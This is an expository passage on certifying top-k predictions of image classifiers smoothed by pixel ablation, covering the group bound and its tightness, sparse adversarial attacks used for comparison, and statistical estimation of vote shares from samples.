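So far we have used the lemma only to reproduce the bounds of Levine and Feizi. Certifying top-k lists also requires applying it to several rivals at once. This works because "did the base classifier answer horse or deer?" has a yes-or-no answer for every copy, just like "did it answer dog?". Horse and deer together have 0.25 of the votes on the original image, so they have at most 0.25 + Δ(r) on the altered one. The attacker's Δ(r) is now added once for the whole group instead of once per rival.

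Levine and Feizi treat each label independently, but their argument also works for a group of labels. Merging "horse" and "deer" into a single label and repeating the argument limits the change in their combined share to Δ(r), without using the lemma. Extending the derivation to top-k predictions is therefore less difficult than Jia and colleagues suggest when they say that treating labels independently leaves it with no straightforward extension. The lemma adds a description of the classifier that reaches the limit, which is needed to prove that the bound is the best possible.

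### The condition for k labels

On the original image, the label to be certified has share p, and its k strongest rivals have shares q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₖ. For the dog image with k = 3, p is 0.40 and the rivals' shares are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30.

The label stays in the top k if no set of k rivals can all reach its share. It is therefore enough to show that in every set of k rivals, the one with the fewest votes after the attack stays below p − Δ(r). Choose any t rivals from such a set. Then

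- the lowest share in the whole set is no higher than the lowest share among the t chosen rivals
- the lowest share among the t rivals is no higher than their average
- their average is at most the sum of their original shares plus Δ(r), divided by t, by the bound for groups.

For a given t, this limit is lowest if the t chosen rivals are the ones with the smallest original shares. The attacker, on the other hand, may aim at any k rivals, and the k strongest are the worst case, because exchanging a rival for a stronger one can only raise the limit. Let Sₜ = q₁ + … + qₜ be the sum of the t smallest shares among the k strongest rivals. The label is then certain to stay in the top k if

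p − Δ(r) > min over t = 1, …, k of (Sₜ + Δ(r)) / t.

This is Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues, and the certified radius is the largest r that satisfies it. As r grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so repeatedly halving the range of candidates finds the radius. Because the shares are estimates in practice, the published version replaces the exact values with a lower bound on the label's share and upper bounds on its rivals' shares. It also rounds these bounds to values that a vote share can take.

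The proof assumes that the shared region has room for all the votes assigned to it, which is true whenever the condition holds. The condition implies that p is larger than Δ(r), so the rivals have at most 1 − p of the votes in total, which is less than the 1 − Δ(r) that the shared region can hold.

Because the right side is a minimum, the label only has to exceed the limit for one value of t. Each t thus gives a complete proof of its own, and the certified radius is the largest that any of them provides. Solving the inequality for Δ(r) makes the comparison easy:

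Δ(r) < (t·p − Sₜ) / (t + 1).

For the dog image and k = 3, this gives:

| t | Rivals in the group | Δ(r) must be below | Pixels certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deer | 0.150 | 3 |
| 2 | deer, horse | 0.183 | 4 |
| 3 | deer, horse, cat | 0.163 | 3 |

The certified radius is therefore 4, from t = 2. Only this value of t matches the attacker's task, which is to raise "deer" and "horse" together. With t = 1, the theorem repeats the label-by-label calculation and gives "deer" the entire budget. With t = 3, it also averages over "cat", as if the attacker could move surplus votes from "cat" to the other two.

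### Pouring the budget over the weakest rivals

The minimum in the theorem is the highest vote share that the k strongest rivals can all reach at the same time when the attacker can add a total of Δ(r) to their shares. To reach it, the attacker raises the lowest share until it equals the next lowest, then raises those two together, and so on until Δ(r) is used up.

With four changed pixels, the attacker can add a total of 0.182 to the probabilities of the other labels. The first 0.05 raises "deer" to 0.15, level with "horse". The remaining 0.132 is split equally between the two and raises both to 0.216. "Cat", already at 0.30, receives none. "Dog" falls to 0.218, only 0.002 above "deer" and "horse". With five changed pixels, "deer" and "horse" reach 0.236 and "dog" falls to 0.178, so the proof fails.

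The water level always equals the minimum in the theorem. Suppose the level is h and the water covers m columns. The water above them totals m·h − Sₘ = Δ(r), so h = (Sₘ + Δ(r)) / m. For any other number t of columns, t·h − Sₜ is at most Δ(r), because it leaves out the water above some covered columns if t < m, and adds only zero or negative terms, from columns that reach or rise above the surface, if t > m. Hence h ≤ (Sₜ + Δ(r)) / t for every t, with equality at t = m.

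To push a label out of a longer list, the attacker has to raise a weaker rival and split the budget among more rivals. For the dog image, the certified radius grows from one pixel at k = 1 to four at k = 3. The label-by-label calculation accounts for two of the three extra pixels, because "deer" has far fewer votes than "cat", and the shared budget accounts for the third. For k = 2, 4 and 5, the theorem certifies two, five and six pixels, respectively.

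How much the shared budget strengthens the certificate depends on how the votes are distributed among the rivals. Suppose that "dog" has 40% of the votes again, but "cat" has 30%, "horse" 29% and "deer" 1%. For k = 3, the attacker then uses the whole budget to raise "deer", and the theorem certifies four pixels with t = 1, the same number as the label-by-label calculation. The gain is greatest when the k strongest rivals have equal shares, because the attacker then has to raise all of them by the same amount. The label can then tolerate a Δ(r) 2k/(k + 1) times as large as under separate bounds. This factor is 1.5 for k = 3 and 1.67 for k = 5, and it is below 2 for every k.

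The theorem also covers labels that are not in first place. For example, a photograph of a car might get 55% of the votes for "truck", 25% for "automobile", 8% for "ship", 7% for "airplane" and 5% for "bird". The smoothed classifier gets this image wrong, so "automobile" has no top-1 certificate. For k = 3, however, "truck" can occupy only one of the three places despite its lead of 30 percentage points, so the attacker still has to lift both "ship" and "airplane" above "automobile". The bound with t = 2 certifies "automobile" for up to two changed pixels, while separate bounds certify it for only one.

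### A rule that needs only the label's own share

A simpler condition follows from the fact that all shares add up to 1. Suppose that a label has more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes on the altered image. If k rivals had at least as many votes each, the k + 1 labels would together have more than all the votes. So the label must be in the top k whenever

p − Δ(r) > 1/(k + 1).

The rule is also a special case of the theorem. The k strongest rivals have at most 1 − p of the votes between them. Putting 1 − p in place of Sₖ in the bound for t = k gives

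p − Δ(r) > (1 − p + Δ(r)) / k,

and multiplying by k and collecting terms turns this into the rule. For k = 1, it is the majority certificate, with its threshold of one half.

The following table shows the vote share that the rule requires for a radius of five pixels, with the default settings of Jia and colleagues:

| Labels returned | CIFAR-10, 50 pixels kept | ImageNet, 1,000 pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
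| 1 | 72.2% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 34.6% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 26.2% |

A label on an ImageNet photograph can be guaranteed to stay in the top three with little more than a third of the votes, however the other votes are split. Moving from top-1 to top-3 lowers the required share by 25 percentage points on both datasets. Adding a fourth or fifth label helps much less, because 1/(k + 1) falls more slowly as k grows.

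The rule ignores how the votes are split among the rivals, so it can certify a smaller radius than the theorem does. For the dog image, the rule certifies three pixels and the theorem certifies four. For the car, the theorem certifies two pixels, but the rule certifies none because "automobile" has exactly a quarter of the votes before any attack. The rule gives the same radius as the theorem when the k strongest rivals have all the remaining votes and their shares are similar enough for the water to cover every column.

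Returning more labels also raises the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. Setting p = 1 in the rule gives Δ(r) < k/(k + 1), and the full theorem cannot improve on this limit. An attacker who controls half of the votes can bring one rival level with a unanimous label, but bringing three rivals level with it takes three quarters of the votes. For a fixed number of kept pixels, returning three labels instead of one therefore roughly doubles the largest possible radius, from 13 to 27 pixels on CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept and from 34 to 68 on ImageNet with 1,000 kept. Only images with nearly unanimous votes can come close to these limits.

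### The same argument with Gaussian noise

The idea of a shared budget is older than the certificate for ablation. In their earlier paper on Gaussian noise, Jia and colleagues proved a top-k theorem of the same form. In it, the certified radius R, now an l2 distance, is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(Sₜ) + R/σ) / t,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The left side is the smallest share that the label can have after an attack of size R. On the right is the largest share that the t rivals can have together, divided by t. The only difference from the theorem for ablation is in how a share moves under attack: ablation subtracts or adds Δ(r), while Gaussian noise shifts Φ⁻¹ of the share by R/σ. For k = 1, the equation reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

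With Gaussian noise, how much of a label's vote share an attacker can remove depends on the size of that share. At R = σ/2, a label with 50% of the votes can fall to 31%, but one with 99% can fall only to about 97%. Under ablation, either label can lose the full Δ(r).

Gaussian noise can turn either the original or the altered image into any noisy copy, but copies become gradually more typical of the altered image the further they lie in the direction of the attack. The least robust classifier gives the label to all copies on the side of a flat boundary away from the altered image. A label with 99% of the votes must cover almost all copies, including nearly all of those typical of the altered image, and it keeps these votes under attack. Under ablation, however, even a label with 99% of the votes may depend on every copy that only the original image can produce, and the attack removes all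 of these copies.

For t > 1, the Gaussian equation has no closed-form solution, so Jia and colleagues solve it numerically for each t and take the largest radius. With the vote shares of the dog image and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.068 for k = 1. For k = 3, t = 1, 2 and 3 give radii of 0.257, 0.260 and 0.227, so t = 2 is again best, but here it improves only slightly on separate bounds.

All of these radii are far below the 1.73 needed to cover a single colour pixel. Certifying one pixel with the same vote shares would require a σ of about 3.3, more than three times the range from black to white. A base classifier could hardly recognise anything through that much noise, so it would not produce the same shares.

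Against the faint, spread-out changes that the l2 norm describes well, longer lists help considerably. With σ = 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified the following shares of test images for changes of l2 size below 0.5:

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

A longer list contains the true label more often even without an attack, so part of this improvement is unrelated to robustness. As the attack grew, the differences in results between values of k stayed about the same on ImageNet but shrank on CIFAR-10.

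These figures do not show how much of the result is due to the shared budget. In *MultiGuard*, Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) measured its effect for a related task, in which the classifier should find as many as possible of the several objects in a photograph. Their theorem, which includes the Gaussian top-k theorem as a special case, groups the rivals as before. It also groups the true labels, since an attacker who wants to remove two of them from the list has to remove both within one budget.

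The test used 500 images from VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object and an average of 2.5 per image. The classifier returned three labels, and the attacker could make changes of l2 size up to 0.5. On average, the bounds for groups raised the proportion of an image's true labels guaranteed to stay in the list from 48.8% to 66.4%. They also raised the guaranteed proportion of correct labels among the three returned from 23.6% to 31.3%.

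Most of this gain probably comes from grouping the true labels. The earlier Gaussian theorem, which groups only the rivals, guaranteed 51.6% of the true labels when applied to each one separately, not much more than the 48.8% guaranteed without any grouping. This comparison is slightly unfair to that theorem, because it also counts an image's other true labels as rivals. Still, the small improvement is consistent with the result for the dog image under Gaussian noise, where sharing the budget among the rivals increased the radius by only about 1%.

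## How close the bound is to the best possible

Jia and colleagues also found that their theorem certifies almost as many changed pixels as any proof based on the vote shares alone could. If r is the certified radius, no such proof can cover r + 1 changed pixels when the smoothed classifier returns one label, or r + 2 when it returns several.

Their Theorem 2 proves this by counterexample. For every attack above the limit, they construct a base classifier that has the known vote shares on the original image, but for which the attack pushes the label out of the top k, or at least into a tie. A proof that covered the attack would also have to hold for this base classifier, so no such proof exists.

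The theorem has three conditions:

- C(d − r − 2, e − 1) is at least 1. This means that changing one more pixel always gives the attacker at least one more copy.
- The lower bound on the label's share and the upper bounds on the shares of its k strongest rivals add up to at most 1.
- The lower bound on the label's share and the upper bounds on the shares of all other labels add up to at least 1.

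The first condition holds whenever r is at most d − e − 1. For CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept, that limit is 973 pixels, well above the top-3 radius, which cannot exceed 27. The other two conditions ensure that a base classifier with exactly these shares can exist, since k + 1 labels cannot have more than 100% of the votes and every copy must get some label. Both hold if the shares are known exactly. With estimated shares, the second condition can fail when k + 1 labels have nearly all the votes, because the upper bounds are deliberately a little too high. The certificate is then still valid, but Theorem 2 does not show that it is the best possible.

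### Building the worst base classifier

Take the dog image again, with three labels returned and 50 of 1,024 pixels kept. Its certified radius is four, so suppose that an attacker changes five pixels, which affects 22.2% of the copies. The counterexample labels the copies in the three regions as follows, in percent of all copies of one image:

| Label | Original only | Shared | Altered only | Share before the attack | Share after the attack |
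|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 22.2 | 17.8 | 0 | 40 | 17.8 |
| cat | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| horse | 0 | 15 | 8.6 | 15 | 23.6 |
| deer | 0 | 10 | 13.6 | 10 | 23.6 |
| frog | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the original image, the votes follow the least favourable arrangement from the previous section. The copies that only the altered image can produce are split between "horse" and "deer" so that both end up with the same total vote. After the attack, "dog" is in fourth place.

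Before the attack, this base classifier has exactly the shares in the example. It cannot be ruled out from those shares alone, so no guarantee based only on them can cover "dog" against five changed pixels. The certified radius of four is therefore the best possible here, although k is 3 and the theorem would allow for one more pixel.

For k = 1, all the new copies go to the runner-up. The dog image then has a radius of one pixel. If the attacker changes two pixels, "dog" falls from 40% to 30.5% and "cat" rises from 30% to 39.5%.

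### Whole votes and the extra pixel

In the dog example, the new copies could be divided so that "horse" and "deer" were nearly tied. An exact split is not always possible because there are finitely many copies and each counts as one whole vote.

The ten-pixel image illustrates the problem. Each copy keeps two pixels, so there are 45 copies. Suppose the smoothed classifier returns two labels. The label to be certified has 20 votes, and its rivals have 7, 7, 6 and 5. Changing one pixel affects nine copies. In the worst case, the label falls to 11 votes and the attacker can divide nine new votes between the two strongest rivals. The water level from the previous section is (7 + 7 + 9)/2 = 11.5. Since 11 is below 11.5, the certificate fails for one pixel and the radius is 0.

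But no label can have 11.5 votes, so the attacker can bring one rival to 12 and the other to 11. The first overtakes the label and the second ties with it. The attacker needs to change a second pixel to put the label strictly behind both. Changing two pixels affects 17 copies, which lowers the label to 3 votes and raises the rivals to 15 and 16.

Jia and colleagues handle this difficulty by raising each of the weaker rivals only to within one vote of the water level. They then let the attacker change one more pixel to make up for the missing vote. Their first condition guarantees that this pixel takes at least one more vote from the label and adds at least one to the attacker's budget, which is just enough to put all k rivals strictly ahead. The extra pixel usually has a much larger effect. On the dog image, a sixth changed pixel would give the attacker another 3.8% of all votes.

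The extra pixel is unnecessary, however, if a tie counts as a failure. When the certificate fails at r + 1 pixels, the label's remaining votes are at or below the water level. The attacker has enough budget to lift the weaker rivals to exactly that number of votes, and doing so takes only whole votes, so the attacker can always force at least a tie. Under the wording of Theorem 2, a tie is enough for every k, and the proof for k = 1 relies on ties. By the same standard, the radius is also the best possible for longer lists. This argument is not in the paper, which claims only that the radius is "almost tight" for k above 1.

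For Gaussian noise, Jia and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that their l2 radius is exactly tight for every k, under the second and third conditions alone. Gaussian noise is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem they can enlarge or shrink a region of noisy copies until its probability has the required value. An l2 change can also be slightly larger than the radius, which is enough to break a tie, whereas the number of changed pixels can only grow by one at a time. But Gaussian noise also makes the proof harder, because its copies are not equally likely and the regions have to be built one after another by induction. Under ablation the copies are equally likely, so only the number of copies in a region matters.

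### Rounding to a single vote

For a single label, Jia and colleagues make one theoretical improvement, which also relies on votes being whole numbers. A vote share must be a multiple of 1/C(d, e), so they round the lower bound on the label's share up to the next multiple and the upper bounds on its rivals' shares down. In the ten-pixel example, a label with at least 61% of the 45 votes has at least 27.45 votes, so it must have at least 28, or 62.2%. Rounding can't reduce the radius, so theirs is at least as large as the one from Levine and Feizi's gap certificate.

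On real images, this rounding has no practical effect. One unit is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ for CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept, and below 10⁻²¹²⁸ for ImageNet with 1,000 kept. Rounding can change the certified radius only if the gap between the two leading labels misses the required value by less than two units. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, is too coarse to show a difference that small. The estimates of the shares are coarser still, because in a sample of 100,000 copies, each vote stands for about 3 × 10⁸⁰ possible CIFAR-10 copies.

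Jia and colleagues report "negligible differences" in certified top-1 accuracy between the two formulas on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and do not list separate results for each. For k = 1, the proof that the radius cannot be improved is the more useful result, because in practice it applies equally to the older gap certificate, which Levine and Feizi published without such a proof.

### What a tight bound assumes

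A certificate is tight only relative to the information it uses. The majority certificate is the best possible given only the leading label's share, because all the other votes might go to a single rival. Likewise, the top-k rule that p − Δ(r) must exceed 1/(k + 1) is the best possible given only the label's own share, because k rivals might split the rest equally.

Theorem 2 covers all base classifiers with the given vote shares, including strange ones. The base classifier in the table above outputs "dog" whenever one of five particular pixels is visible in its original colour. If one of them is visible in the attacker's colour, it outputs "horse" or "deer", regardless of the other 49 visible pixels. Jia and colleagues construct such a classifier for one image and one attack.

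Guarding against such classifiers can lower the certified number of changed pixels by several. The certificate guarantees that "dog" stays in the top three after four changed pixels. If the votes for every label were spread evenly over the original image's copies, "dog" would stay there after nine, even if the attacker could choose the label of every new copy.

Proving such a larger radius would require knowing more about the base classifier than its vote shares. Jia and colleagues suggest this for future work, and research on randomized smoothing in general has begun to use such information. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) limits how quickly the base classifier's output can change. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) uses the structure of the data.

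### Eight pixels proved, 31 needed by an attack

In Levine and Feizi's MNIST results with 45 of 784 pixels kept, the median certified robustness is 8 pixels, while an attack needs to change a median of 31. These figures give an idea of how far the certificate can be from a trained network's robustness.

They used the Pointwise attack from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). It first turns random pixels black or white until the classifier makes a mistake. Then it goes through the changed pixels repeatedly and restores each one it can while keeping the image misclassified. It stops when it cannot restore any single changed pixel, so a smaller set of changes may still exist elsewhere in the image.

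Levine and Feizi ran the attack ten times per image from different random starting points and kept the best result. Each query to the smoothed classifier required the base classifier to label 10,000 ablated copies of the image, so they attacked only 275 test images, whereas the median of 8 comes from the whole test set. They also counted the attack as successful if the smoothed classifier abstained, which it does when the leading labels have too similar numbers of votes. Their adversarial images therefore lie on the border between two digits. Forcing a wrong answer would take at least as many pixels, so counting abstentions makes the gap between 8 and 31 smaller, if anything.

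With 45 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 pixels for a single label, so the certificate could not have come close to 31 on any image. The limit is 11 because 12 changed pixels influence 51.1% of the copies. Since the bound is tight, some base classifier with a unanimous vote fails when 12 pixels change. If the trained network withstands 12 or more, it is because it differs from this worst case.

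Such a difference is likely because the certificate treats every copy that contains a changed pixel as misclassified. When 31 pixels of an MNIST image have changed, about 85% of the copies contain at least one of them. But on average a copy contains fewer than two changed pixels and more than 43 unchanged ones, and a network that has learned to recognise digits from scattered pixels will often still give the right label.

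The attack may also have been weak. Levine and Feizi support their choice by noting that the Pointwise attack needed a median of 9 pixels on an unprotected network, while an established gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner needed a mean of 8.5. This suggests that the two attacks are comparable on ordinary networks, but the comparison is rough because it sets a median against a mean and the figures come from different networks. The Pointwise attack also may not work equally well on networks that resist attacks.

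Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, provide evidence that it does not. They compared it with two attacks of their own. CornerSearch tries extreme colours on every single pixel, ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's scores, and then tests combinations of the most effective ones. PGD₀ follows the gradient and keeps only a fixed number of changed pixels at each step. On an ordinary MNIST network, the Pointwise attack needed a median of 8 pixels and CornerSearch 7. The differences were much larger in another experiment, which measured how many of 500 MNIST images various networks still classified correctly when the attacks could change 15 pixels:

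| Training of the network | Pointwise | CornerSearch | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Against l∞ attacks | 1.6% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Against l2 attacks | 73.0% | 55.4% | 34.0% |
| Against l0 attacks | 55.8% | 39.8% | 74.6% |

(The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.) On each of the four networks, at least one other attack was stronger than the Pointwise attack. For the network trained against l2 attacks, relying on the Pointwise attack alone would have overestimated the accuracy by 39 percentage points. No single attack was the strongest on all four networks, so Schott and colleagues recommend taking the best result from many different ones.

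Neither attack transfers easily to a classifier smoothed by ablation. PGD₀ needs a gradient, and a vote count has none. An attacker who knows the base classifier could try to follow its average gradient over many ablated copies. Levine and Feizi mention a similar method for classifiers smoothed under the l2 norm, but they did not adapt it because the results would no longer have been directly comparable with those for other defences. CornerSearch needs only scores, but with the settings that Croce and Hein used for MNIST, it can make almost half a million queries per image. At 10,000 ablated copies per query, that is nearly five billion runs of the base classifier.

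A later attack, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), needs fewer queries. It starts from a random set of changed pixels, repeatedly exchanges some of them for others, and keeps an exchange if it brings the classifier closer to an error. With up to 50 pixels changed per ImageNet image, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of the images, compared with 81.2% under PGD₀ and 72.0% under CornerSearch, although CornerSearch had 60 times as many queries. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist l2 attacks, with 24 changed pixels, Sparse-RS raised the error rate to 85.7%, compared with 59.3% for CornerSearch. Under ablation, a search of 10,000 queries would still require 100 million runs of the base classifier per image, but an attacker could use fewer ablated copies of the image per query during the search and the full number only to check the result.

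Researchers have mostly tested later few-pixel attacks on other defences. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) evaluates its attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained with adversarial examples, with 20 changed pixels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) covers three kinds of defence: adversarial training, cleaning images before classification, and detecting attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes BruSLeAttack (2024) as the state of the art among few-pixel attacks that use only a classifier's scores. It tests that attack against several randomized defences, changing 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 and 300 on ImageNet. None of these evaluations appears to include a classifier smoothed by ablation.

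The figure of 31 pixels therefore still comes from the Pointwise attack alone. A stronger attack could lower it, but is unlikely to lower it below 9, because at least half of the test images have a guarantee for 8. It is not known how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the network. There is no comparable figure for top-k predictions, because Jia and colleagues report certified accuracies but no attacks on their smoothed classifiers.

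## Estimating vote shares from samples

The certificates so far require exact vote shares, but an image has too many ablated copies to label them all. Jia and colleagues run the base classifier on n = 100,000 random copies per image and count the votes. Because the observed shares can be off by chance, they use a lower confidence bound for the certified label's share and upper confidence bounds for its rivals' shares. Both adjustments can only reduce the certified radius. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is fixed in advance and is 0.001 by default.

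### A bound for one share

The bounds on vote shares come from a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the base classifier labels ten random copies and calls all ten "dog". If the true share of "dog" is p, this happens with probability p¹⁰, which reaches 0.001 at p = 0.501. Any smaller share would make the result less probable than α = 0.001, so the lower bound is 0.501. Ten unanimous votes therefore show, with 99.9% confidence, that "dog" has more than half of all votes.

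If a label gets x of n votes, its lower bound is the point below which a true share would give x or more votes with probability less than α. The bound can exceed the true share only if the label happens to get an unusually large number of votes, and the probability of that is at most α. In formulas, the bound is

B(α; x, n − x + 1),

the value below which a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1 has probability α. Standard statistical software computes it directly. The upper bound for a rival with x votes is B(1 − α; x + 1, n − x).

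If "dog" gets 40,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.3952, about half a percentage point below the observed share. This gap shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Bounding one label or all of them

Jia and colleagues described two ways to bound the vote shares for top-k certificates in their earlier paper on Gaussian noise. BinoCP computes a lower bound for the certified label only and uses all the remaining votes as the upper bound for each rival. SimuEM bounds each label's share using that label's own count.

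With c labels, SimuEM applies the Bonferroni correction by calculating each bound at confidence 1 − α/c. Each bound then fails with probability at most α/c, so the probability that at least one fails is at most c · α/c = α. This holds even if the errors are dependent, which matters here because each sample votes for only one label.

Two established methods for bounding several vote shares at once are unsuitable here. Goodman's method requires an expected count of at least five for every label, but many of the 1,000 ImageNet labels get almost no votes. Sison and Glaz's method provides only approximate confidence, which may be slightly below the chosen level.

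For the dog image of the previous sections, with votes in exactly the assumed proportions, the two methods give these bounds:

| Label | Votes out of 100,000 | BinoCP | SimuEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40,000 | at least 39.52% | at least 39.42% |
| cat | 30,000 | at most 60.48% | at most 30.54% |
| horse | 15,000 | at most 60.48% | at most 15.42% |
| deer | 10,000 | at most 60.48% | at most 10.36% |

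The top-k theorem sums the upper bounds of the weakest rivals among the k strongest. Under BinoCP, the bounds for three rivals would sum to an impossible 181% of the votes. Jia and colleagues therefore cap each sum at 1 minus the lower bound for the certified label, since the rivals together cannot have more than that. The cap uses a bound they already have, so it adds no further risk of error. They also apply it to SimuEM, where the separate safety margins can make the sum too large.

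With the cap, BinoCP gives the same total for any number of rivals, so the best bound in the theorem always divides this total by k. The condition then reduces to the rule derived earlier, that p − Δ(r) must exceed 1/(k + 1).

With exact shares, "dog" was certain to stay in the top three after four changed pixels, but with either set of estimated bounds, the certified radius is three. At four pixels, "dog" led "horse" and "deer" by only 0.002 in the worst case, less than the uncertainty in the estimates. SimuEM would need about 1.6 million copies to certify the fourth pixel. For k = 1, the certified radius falls from one pixel with exact shares to zero with SimuEM. BinoCP's lower bound on the share for "dog" is less than one half, too low to confirm that "dog" is in first place.

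### Many weak rivals or a few strong ones

SimuEM helps most when the other votes are spread over many labels. Suppose that a label on an ImageNet photograph gets 45,400 of 100,000 votes, the method keeps 1,000 pixels per copy and the smoothed classifier returns three labels. The certified radius then depends on the other 54,600 votes as follows:

| The other votes | Pixels certified with BinoCP | Pixels certified with SimuEM |
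|---|---|---|
| 3 rivals with 18,200 each | 11 | 10 |
| 42 rivals with 1,300 each | 11 | 19 |

BinoCP gives the same result in both cases because it does not use the distribution of votes among the rivals. In the first case, three rivals hold all the remaining votes, so bounding each rival separately does not help. SimuEM certifies one pixel fewer than BinoCP there because its lower bound for the leading label is slightly lower. In the second case, SimuEM bounds each rival's share at about 1.5%, so an attacker would have to raise three labels from at most that level.

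This loss grows slowly with the number of labels. For a label with 40% of the votes, the safety margin is 0.48 percentage points for a single bound, 0.58 for ten simultaneous bounds and 0.74 for a thousand. The margin for a thousand bounds is only about 50% wider than for one, even though each of the thousand may fail with a probability of only one in a million.

Jia and colleagues found that SimuEM worked better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones in their Gaussian experiments with k = 3. Certifying a large radius requires a label to have most of the votes, so the few remaining votes already limit the share of any other label. For ablation, they use SimuEM, which also gave higher top-1 accuracy than the BinoCP-style estimate of Levine and Feizi.

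Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on the vote share stays below 1, because it is the nth root of the permitted failure probability. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 with BinoCP. With SimuEM it is about 0.9999 for 10 labels and 0.99986 for 1,000. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, attributes the sharp drop at the end of many accuracy curves to this ceiling. With Gaussian noise, the ceiling limits the certified radius, which would otherwise grow without limit as the share approached 1. With ablation, the radius has a finite maximum even at a share of 1, and the ceiling is high enough to reach it. For top-3 predictions with the default settings, 100,000 unanimous votes are enough to certify the maximum of 27 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 68 on ImageNet.

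### Predicting the list

The certification algorithm takes a label and returns a radius, or abstains if the bounds cannot place the label in the top k even without an attack. In the accuracy experiments this label is the true one. A user who does not know the true label has to choose one before counting the votes for the certificate. For top-1 certificates, users usually choose it from a small separate pilot sample, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes. Using the same votes to choose the leading label and bound its share would favour labels that did well by chance.

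Finding the whole list is a separate task. The prediction algorithm in the Gaussian paper by Jia and colleagues uses nothing but vote counts, so it works with ablated copies too:

1. Draw n random copies and count the votes for each label.
2. Rank the k + 1 labels with the most votes, breaking ties at random.
3. Compare each of the first k labels with the one directly below it. If the two had equal true shares, how probable would a split at least as uneven as the observed one be?
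4. Return the first k labels if this probability is at most α in every comparison. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose the dog image gets only 1,000 votes: 400 for "dog", 300 for "cat", 150 for "horse", 100 for "deer" and 50 for "frog". For k = 3, the algorithm compares 400 with 300, 300 with 150, and 150 with 100. The first probability is about 0.0002 and the second is far smaller, but the third is about 0.002. That is above 0.001, so the algorithm abstains. With 10,000 votes in the same proportions, it would return the list.

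The algorithm is stricter than it needs to be for an unordered list. If "dog" and "cat" were almost tied for first place, it would abstain, even if "horse" were so far ahead of "deer" that the top three labels were not in doubt.

The comparisons use the full α without a Bonferroni correction, even though the algorithm picks the labels to compare by looking at the votes. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) justifies this. It proves that, under mild conditions, an ordinary two-sided comparison between the leader and the runner-up is enough to establish that the leader is truly ahead of all the others, however many there are. It also extends the result to lower ranks. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the procedure as testing first place against second, then second against third, and so on down the ranking.

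According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), Hung and Fithian's proof may have a gap because they implicitly assume that a certain probability is uniformly distributed when it is not. The paper constructs a test that is valid without this assumption. The criticism does not affect certified radii, which rely only on Clopper-Pearson bounds and the Bonferroni correction.

Prediction and certification each have their own failure probability:

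| | Prediction | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Result | a list of k labels | a radius for one label |
| Error with probability at most α | the list is wrong | the radius is too large |
| Reason to abstain | neighbouring labels have similar vote counts | the bounds do not place the label in the top k |

If a user runs both algorithms with α = 0.001, the probability that at least one makes an error is at most 0.002. There is no such limit on how often either abstains. The certificate describes the smoothed classifier with exact vote shares, so it guarantees that the label stays in the true top k of an attacked image. The prediction algorithm may still abstain on that image, because an attacker may be able to bring two labels' vote shares too close together.

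The failure probability also applies to each image separately, so a few certificates in a large test set may be wrong. Jia and colleagues account for this with an inequality from Cohen and colleagues. Their certified top-3 accuracy at five pixels is 69.2% on 500 ImageNet images, and the inequality gives a lower bound of 68.4% with 99% confidence.

### Using fewer copies

Sampling is the most compute-intensive part of certification. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Recent work has tried to reduce this computation or use the same votes more effectively. The methods below certify only a single top label, but some would also work for lists.

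Many images do not need 100,000 copies. If the first 100 copies of an ImageNet photograph all get the same label, BinoCP certifies 57 pixels for top-3 predictions, compared with 68 if all 100,000 copies agree. But the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Checking the bound after every vote and stopping once it is good enough gives it many chances to be wrong, so the total failure probability can exceed α.

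Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. One version recalculates the bound only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The kth recalculated bound may fail with probability at most α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues.

Another version uses each possible share to set the odds in a betting game. If the assumed share is correct, the game is fair, and the probability that the bettor's money ever grows to 1/α times the starting amount is at most α. The method rules out a share once the money has grown that much, which means a thousandfold when α is 0.001.

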